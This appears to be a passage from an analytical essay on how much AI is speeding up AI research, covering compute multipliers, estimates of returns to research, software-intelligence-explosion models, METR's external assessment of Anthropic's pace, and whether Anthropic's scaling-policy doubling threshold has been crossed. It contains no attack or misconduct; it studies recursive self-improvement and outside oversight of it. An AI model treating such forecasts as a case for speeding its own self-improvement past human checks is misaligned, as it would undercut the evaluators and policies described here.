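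Jaffe and Sherburn then calculate a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a certain score and an AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. It cost $282 per attempt, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

In Greenblatt's formula, this gain in experiment efficiency multiplies compute instead of labor. If a whole lab became 2.3 times as efficient with its experiments, research would go 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45), and AI progress about 1.3 times as fast. Combined with Kwa's 2.83x for labor, this would slightly more than double the speed of AI progress.

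The effect on the CES ceiling is larger. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labor with the original compute multiplies research by at most 2.2x. If each chip-hour becomes worth 2.3 of the original chip-hours, the ceiling rises to 5.1x. An AI with good judgment about experiments can therefore speed up a lab that already has more labor than it can use.

The gains from better experiments can't always be added to a reported uplift. Serial labor acceleration covers everything AI does for the staff, so a careful survey answer already includes them. Kwa's figure comes from code output and leaves them out, so they can be added to it. But the full 2.3x would apply only if AI chose all of the lab's experiments and outperformed the lab's staff by as much as it outperformed people in the benchmark.

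TasteVal also includes a small test of whether thought can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It used the chip 1.38 times as efficiently, while the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval runs from 0.86x to 2.18x, so the gain could be due to chance. Repeating the test with far more thinking would show whether the benefit levels off, as a low σ would predict.

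The 2.3x may not apply directly to a leading lab, because the tasks use one chip and give quick, clear scores, while a lab runs many experiments at once and often has to invent its own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AI, because the experts had not faced this harder version.

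The AIs also had weaknesses that could matter more in larger projects. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of 540 of the AIs' final submissions contained a structurally new idea, although none of the experts' did either. The benchmark gives everyone a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether an AI can choose a problem worth solving.

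The rate of improvement depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. This is probably because scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so an AI that ends up slightly better than an expert may have matched the expert many hours earlier. Saving those hours helps a lab that is short of chips, but it doesn't mean that the lab's research results are 2.3 times as good.

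The distinction greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The 2028 date assumes that the trend continues and that the skills TasteVal doesn't test, including choosing problems, improve just as quickly.

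## Testing whether progress would accelerate on its own

If AI doubles a lab's pace of progress this year, in three years the lab could be back at its old pace or moving fifty times as fast. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, progress keeps speeding up without any new chips or staff, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. Otherwise, the lab gets a one-time speedup that gradually fades.

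### Two labs that start at the same speed

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference with a lab whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the lab's software, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

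| AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress slows only if the work needed for the next doubling more than doubles. In the accelerating version, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

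### Where r comes from

The returns to research, r, put this comparison into one number. By the law of motion, the growth rate of software efficiency is

Ȧ/A = δR^λ A^(−β)

If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the effect of more research must have exactly offset the effect of harder ideas. With g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for that of research input, this means that λg_R = βg_A, and so

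r = g_A / g_R = λ/β

Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research input R then rises in proportion to A, as in both versions of the example. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), and this rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

The parameter r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. At r = 1, doubling the research doubles the AI workforce, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time as the last. Forecasters like this measure because they can estimate it from the work of human researchers, before AI has automated anything.

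Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. In Forethought's example, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

When r is close to 1, the size of the initial speedup matters more than whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat these separately. They use the scenario from the 2024 researcher interviews, with 30 AI copies at 30 times human speed for each employee, and assume that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They estimate that software has been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speedup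 cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. They also use 0.3 in place of λ, partly because experiment compute stays fixed. With these numbers, an eightfold initial speedup and no limit on software, the first ten doublings take 4.2 months at r = 0.9 and 3.4 months at r = 1.1. With a twofold initial speedup, the ten doublings take four times as long.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that such a lab would make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. They attribute half of past progress to software, so three years of AI progress without new chips requires six years' worth of software progress. Their model also lowers r steadily as software approaches a limit, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated lab, though they describe this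 distance as especially uncertain.

### Published estimates of r

Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI made several estimates by comparing how fast efficiency grew in different kinds of software with how fast the number of researchers grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for language models and image recognition, which Tadepalli reports alongside the others.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central r | Range |
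|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Forethought | AI software, with hardware growing | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software, with fixed hardware | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation, with fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
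| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values on both sides of 1. The estimates also aren't independent. Davidson and Houlden start from Erdil's figure for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
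| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden change the unit of software to parallel copies, so any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI workers counts as one doubling. A lab that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model, which they judge to be worth about two doublings, or four times as many workers. Since r counts doublings of software, this adjustment roughly doubles r.

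As a check, they also estimate r without counting gains in ability. They lower the 1.4 to about 1, because efficiency in running models may improve more slowly than efficiency in training them, then raise it to between 1 and 2 for techniques such as distillation. But they don't repeat the three deductions at the end of the table, which would put r between about 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in full. Their case for acceleration with fixed hardware therefore depends on how many extra workers a more capable AI is worth.

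### Counting staff or counting chips

Changing the unit for research input can also move r across the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold (log points are the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple). The staff of leading labs has grown by about 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4-fold, and the supply of AI chips by 1.19 log points a year, or 3.3-fold. The last row of the table is illustrative arithmetic, not a published estimate.

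| Research input counted as | Yearly growth in log points | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff and experiment compute, weighted by spending | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Chips | 1.19 | 0.77 |

The same record of software progress suggests acceleration if we measure research input by staff and a slowdown if we measure it by chips. Either measure could mislead us about a lab with fixed hardware. Counting staff attributes all past progress to people, even though they also had more and more chips for experiments. If we count chips instead, we get the progress that came with each doubling of hardware, but this lab's hardware doesn't double.

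A better test includes both. Suppose that research input is the Cobb-Douglas combination L^a E^(1−a), where L is labor and E is experiment compute. In the past both grew, but with fixed chips only labor does. The returns that matter are then

r = a·g_A / (a·g_L + (1−a)·g_E)

where g_L and g_E are the past growth rates of labor and experiment compute. With Greenblatt's tentative weight of 0.55 for labor, and experiment compute growing as fast as the chip supply, r is only about 0.5.

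More efficient software should also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought points out that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments at that scale. Including this effect raises r to about 0.65. The increase is modest because past researchers had the same benefit, so their input grew faster than the number of chips.

Counting only staff gives the right answer if experiment compute doesn't matter (a = 1) or if the number of useful experiments hasn't grown (g_E = 0). Davidson and Houlden argue for something close to the second case. Their reason, which is also the basis of Whitfill and Wu's second model, is that the experiments that matter most are about as large as the leading models. Anyone who uses 1.07 for a lab with fixed chips needs to argue for one of these cases. Otherwise, with the same growth in efficiency, r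 is well below 1.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli keeps the staff count but objects to letting more AI workers make up for abilities they lack. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Research output can't exceed either of two ceilings:

L + X and L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

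Here L is the number of human researchers, X is the AI labor the chips can supply, measured in researchers, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, lies between 0 and 1.

For example, a lab might have 100 people and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 50 more. Even if the AI learns to do nearly every task, the lab can do at most the work of 150 people, because the same AI labor has to cover more tasks. If the AI can instead do only half of the tasks but the lab can run unlimited copies, the people can concentrate on the other half, which still limits the total. The lab can then do at most the work of 200 people if σ is 0, or about 590 with Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61.

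For acceleration to continue, both ceilings must keep rising fast enough, so each has its own version of r. The efficiency return is the familiar 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For the capability return, Tadepalli converts growth in time horizons into a shrinking human share of the work, counting only the growth due to software, and gets 3.45. Each doubling of total research cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the second ceiling 11-fold. The same doubling of research makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed for acceleration to continue.

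Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The capability return exceeded 1 in 85% of the sets, the efficiency return did in 56%, and both did in 49%. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of self-sustaining acceleration, since he chose the ranges and the data are poor. For example, the staff figures mostly start in late 2022, but his main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

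He considers the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck more robust, because efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate based on the falling cost of running models, 1.17 log points a year, gets half the weight. Three estimates based on training, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, share the other half equally. The 0.09 estimate includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. Without it, the average is 1.08 and r is 1.26. Using only the 0.09 estimate gives an r of about 0.1. If hardware stops growing, labs lose the extra gains that old algorithms bring in larger training runs, so the 0.09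 estimate may be more relevant to this scenario than its one-sixth weight suggests.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, although the top of his range for research input comes from an estimate that includes it. He says the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste because it treats better work on a task as cheaper work.

### Research productivity per point of capability

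Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop as it works now, when AI does only part of the research. They multiply three elasticities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

Progress accelerates on its own if the product is greater than 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

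The first factor, g_A/g_R, equals 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, because the relation between training compute and index scores implies that each log point of algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 index points. For progress to accelerate on its own, the second factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

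The figure is 15% because gaining one index point requires algorithms that are about 15% better, and finding those algorithms takes about 15% more total research. If the better model adds less research than that, the next point takes longer to reach.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no clear speedup at the start and use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey as the later value. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so the uplift grew by 9% per point. This makes the product of the three factors about 0.56, and they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

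They think even 9% is probably too high, given the doubts about the survey. The units also differ, because the survey is about people's productivity and the 15% threshold is for research as a whole. Greenblatt's conversion turns four times the labor into 2.14 times the research, or only 4.9% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates for all algorithmic and data improvements together, the threshold falls to about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

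They also suggest estimating the second factor from a lab's spending. Older studies imply that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. If the lab divides its budget efficiently, the percentage gain in research from 1% more AI labor equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. If one point is worth 30% more AI workers, it raises research by 15% only if that share is about half. If it is worth 15% more, AI workers would have to take up the entire research budget. Labs haven't published the share.

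The size of an index point doesn't affect the conclusion. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, both the 15% and the 9% would fall by about half. But comparing 9% per index point with a threshold calculated for another index, or for doublings of a time horizon, mixes different units.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AIs might become much better at optimizing training code, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that requires scarce data or judgment. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate without economic growth accelerating to match.

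The narrow loop could also stall while another one continues. AI companies spend their revenue on chips and data, which make AI more capable and bring in more revenue. So an r below 1 with fixed hardware doesn't rule out acceleration if labs keep buying chips.

### Research taste as the driver

In the AI Futures Model, a larger AI workforce matters less once AIs have automated coding, because experiment compute limits what it can do. Progress then depends mainly on research taste. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by how much the lab learns from each, so if better taste doubles what the lab learns per experiment, research goes twice as fast on the same chips.

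The model assumes that AIs first replace the researchers with the worst taste, so average taste improves slowly at first. It improves much faster once AIs have better taste than nearly everyone and continue to improve.

If chips are fixed and taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(m−β). Better taste alone can therefore sustain an acceleration if m is greater than β. The forecasters estimate m from how much more the best researchers learn per experiment than typical ones, and from how quickly AIs have moved through the range of human ability on other skills.

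With Eli Lifland's median settings from December 2025, and counting only improvements in research taste, each doubling of the research speedup took 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. Lifland still expected a fairly fast takeoff, partly because the full model includes growing compute.

Whether progress would accelerate on its own depends heavily on the measured rate of improvement in taste, as the TasteVal benchmark shows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the benchmark's recent three-month doubling time implies an m of about 1.2, and the earlier 14-month doubling time implies about 0.26. If research effort and software efficiency had grown at the same rate, β would be near 1, and only the faster trend would be enough for progress to accelerate. This is a rough illustration, because progress on TasteVal's small tasks may not carry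 over to a whole lab.

### Which disagreements come from units

| Model | What better software adds to research | Condition | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | More AI workers, with extra ability counted as more copies | r above 1 | 1.2 |
| Tadepalli | More AI workers, and more tasks they can do | Both returns above 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | More capable AI | More than 15% more research per index point | 9% |
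| AI Futures Model | More learned from each experiment | m above β | Not met at December 2025 medians |

The 1.2 and the 1.07 agree partly by coincidence, because they measure different quantities. Davidson and Houlden count ability as extra copies and then make large deductions for fixed hardware and declining returns, while Tadepalli does neither. His estimate is most comparable to their range of 1 to 2 for efficiency alone.

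The 9% figure may be compatible with both, even though it implies that the loop is only about half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work, while Davidson and Houlden start after AIs have replaced every researcher. The return to research in the 9% calculation is 1, almost the same as Tadepalli's. Progress could therefore fail to sustain itself today and begin to do so after more automation.

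Changing units won't settle how much experiments limit research, whether AIs can develop far better research taste than people, or whether algorithms keep improving when training runs stop growing. To answer the first question, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

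If managers expected a 30% gain from doubling researchers and a 70% gain from doubling both researchers and chips, labor's weight in research would be about one half (log 1.3 / log 1.7). With the earlier growth rates for efficiency, staff and chips, r with fixed hardware would then be between 0.4 and 0.5, before allowing for experiments that need less compute.

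## Checking a speedup against measured capabilities

If AI makes a lab's staff four times as fast, then by Greenblatt's conversion the lab's models should improve about 1.75 times as fast as they would without AI. Anyone who can score the models on a common scale can check this by plotting each model's score against its date, fitting one line to the models from before AI helped much and another to the later ones, and dividing the second slope by the first. A ratio near 1.75 would support the estimate. If the ratio is near 1, the staff may be less productive than they think, the conversion may be too generous, or another input may have slowed down at the same time.

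### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show both slopes, because models soon go from failing most of its questions to answering nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines results from dozens of benchmarks, even though few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI fits one curve to all the scores:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

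C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that were run on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if other models were run on both. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty in human working time, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

The fit determines only the differences between models, so Epoch AI had to choose where zero falls and how large a point is. It did this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

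Doubling a model's gain in points doesn't necessarily double the gain in useful work. Suppose that 10 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. On a benchmark where the model scores 50%, gaining 10 points raises the score by 25 percentage points, to 75%, and gaining 20 raises it by 40, to 90%. On a harder benchmark where the model scores 10%, the same gains raise the score by 15 percentage points, to 25%, and by 40, to 50%. How much more a lab gets done depends on where its tasks lie on the scale.

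Index points are easier to interpret as growth in effective compute. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 index points per log point, a slope of 15 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about tenfold a year, and a slope of 30 points to about 100-fold. A lab progressing "twice as fast" on this scale does in one year what used to take it two.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

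The most direct test so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic described the arrangement as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

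*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say when a finding depended on redacted material, but not what the material was. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

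Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The published part of their evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it.

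| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit to Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the range from 1.1x to 2.9x is the better guide to what we can conclude from the benchmarks.

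METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case those developers' models distort the scale.

The shape of the acceleration is also in dispute. When Anthropic analyzed its own trend in April, it got a ratio of about 1.9x if it placed the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3x if it placed the break at Opus 4.6, the next major release. Very few models came after either break at that time, and Mythos Preview was far above the old line, so a single outlier could have looked like a new trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about a point above the old line.

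The newer internal models make it less likely that a one-time jump is the whole explanation. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). But a mix of a jump and a steeper trend is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points well. Under that reading, a forecaster who extends the trend for another year should expect less progress, because the jump won't repeat.

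### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed the day or two it took to implement each one. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

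If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. The AI progress multiplier is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7x, the figure that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. With AI's share at half, the multiplier falls to 1.3x. (Both figures are slightly low as comparisons with no AI at all, because AI already helped a little during the earlier period.)

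A rival explanation gives coding agents only a small part. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the most capable models' ECI scores had already started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That break came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic showed no such break until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If AI-assisted research were behind the second break, one might expect the industry as a whole to have sped up twice, but it hasn't; each lab sped up once. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning training a year later.

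Epoch AI's analysis of models since 2023 supports the first half of this account. On ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the data best, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted the data nearly as well. METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, so it and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about why the faster pace has continued. Much of METR's evidence on that question is redacted. A second break in OpenAI's trend would be good public evidence for METR's view, since OpenAI's staff now use agents heavily too.

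### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work. On average they said about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

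If the 12x were a serial labor acceleration, Greenblatt's conversion would give an AI progress multiplier of about 3x, well above 1.7x. The two figures can be reconciled in at least three ways.

1. The staff overestimate. A multiplier of 1.7x requires only about 3.5x labor in the same formula.
2. The dates don't match. The slope covers a whole year, while the 12x describes October. In March, near the middle of that year, staff reported 4x, which converts to about 1.75x.
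3. Experiment compute limits what the extra labor can do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labor and compute, 12x labor gives a multiplier of almost exactly 1.7x.

More labor would keep helping under the first two explanations, but under the third, Anthropic is already close to the 1.8x ceiling for that elasticity, and speeding up its staff further would hardly help without more chips. We can't determine which explanation is right from the measured slope.

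METR's central estimate does count against the lowest estimates of labor acceleration, because it is clearly higher. Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55x converts to 1.2x, and Mowshowitz notes that he had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. However, METR would not have been surprised by a slope of 1.3x, which is consistent with such a guess.

A controlled experiment can measure a speedup without relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could inflate the result by doing extra work of little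 value. But the pilot covered only one task, and the 1.8x is relative to Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 itself gave a 2x speedup over no AI, Fable 5 would give 3.6x. The pilot also measured only active working time, so it is weak evidence of how much time people would save on a project that involves weeks of waiting for training runs.

### Whether time horizons show the same acceleration

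METR's time horizons are a second check. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In the November update, the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days). That is 1.2 times as fast, a much smaller speedup than the 1.9x slope on AECI.

Even the 1.2x may overstate the recent change. Fitting the January data from 2024 onward gave a doubling time of 89 days, so the new figure lies between the two older ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months also means tenfold growth a year. On this measure, the pace roughly doubled around 2024, as it did on ECI for the industry as a whole, and there is no clear sign that it doubled again.

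This doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the two measures cover different things.

| | AECI slope | Time-horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | Before and after October 2025 | Overlapping trends that start in 2023 or later |
| Developers | Anthropic | All leading developers |
| Models | Public and unreleased | Public |
| Tasks | A mix of many benchmarks | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |

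The choice of developers alone could explain much of the gap. If horizons had sped up by 1.4x, which is the AECI figure for all developers, the doubling time would have fallen from 131 days to 94. Anthropic's figure of 1.9x would imply 69 days, but nobody has published a horizon trend for Anthropic's internal models.

Kinniment and colleagues also used a new suite with longer tasks. METR's previous change of suite shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, a larger shift than the one from 131 to 110. A real acceleration of 20% would therefore be hard to distinguish from the effect of changing suites.

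Time horizons and ECI scores are only partly compatible. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks longer than about 30 minutes, each doubling in length was a roughly equal step in difficulty, much like a fixed number of ECI points. But doublings between 2 and 30 minutes took much less progress, and the trend since 2023 includes models in that range. The data also stopped at tasks of about 30 hours. If each doubling beyond that takes a larger gain in ability, progress could accelerate while the doubling time stayed steady. If it takes a smaller gain, horizons could grow faster while AI research moved at the same pace. A fair comparison would test Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025, including unreleased ones, on the same suite.

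### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" based on a doubling in the rate of progress. In the version in force since July 2026, this means progress in overall capabilities, and Anthropic may either observe the doubling or expect it. The threshold also depends on whether AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

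In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. The private version of the report was less firm, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

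In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. She relies on the published findings, because she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

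With estimates this close to two, the answer depends on what people count.

| What someone counts | Estimate | Has it doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI slope | 1.9x | Nearly, and the interval includes 2x |
| METR's overall judgment on well-specified tasks | About 2x | About |
| AECI slope with all developers included | 1.4x | No |
| Pace compared with the same period without AI | About 1.7x | No |
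| Speed at which staff say they work | 12x | Yes, many times over |

The policy compares the total pace with a past pace and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. A stricter reader might want the AI progress multiplier in the fourth row to reach two. But the policy refers to overall capabilities, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If progress on open-ended work has not accelerated as much, the overall figure could still be below two.

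The threshold also depends on the scale used to measure progress. At the old slope of about 15 index points a year, effective compute grew roughly tenfold annually, so doubling the slope means 100-fold annual growth. Someone who counts in multiples might instead call 20-fold growth "twice as fast", although that requires a slope only 1.3 times the old one. The policy's number is meaningful only once Anthropic has specified the scale, and a company that can choose the scale afterwards can often choose whether the threshold has been met.

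### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra infers the speedup in labor from the pace of progress, arguing that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speedup of Anthropic's researchers. She also argues that naively continuing the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithms account for between half and two thirds of ordinary progress, so they must improve 2.5x to 3x as fast. Cotra uses 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty. She then gives labor and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so labor must rise by the square of the research speedup, or 4x to 9x.

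That would be enough to double the pace at first. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the necessary serial labor acceleration is about 10x, with wide uncertainty. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12x that staff report.

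The second part assumes that the acceleration compounds, meaning that better AI speeds up researchers further and they build the next improvement sooner. A simplified calculation shows how much this assumption matters. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The calculation assumes that each further two years' worth of progress at the old pace multiplies the current pace by a fixed factor.

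| Change in pace with each block of progress | Months for the next three blocks | Old-pace progress in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 12, 12 | 2 years |
| 1.2x | 10, 8.3, 6.9 | 2.5 years |
| 1.5x | 8, 5.3, 3.6 | 3.5 years |
| 2x | 6, 3, 1.5 | No limit |

If the doubling repeats with every block, infinitely many blocks fit into the next 12 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, but perhaps only after AI had far exceeded human ability. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the lab makes less than four years of old-pace progress in those 12 months. We can't tell from the observed doubling which row is right, because one change in slope doesn't show how the next will compare. If the change came from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, the first row may be closest.

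Cotra's own adjustment for harder ideas also counts against the last row. If uplift has to rise to 10x just to sustain a doubled pace, it would have to rise even faster to double the pace again.

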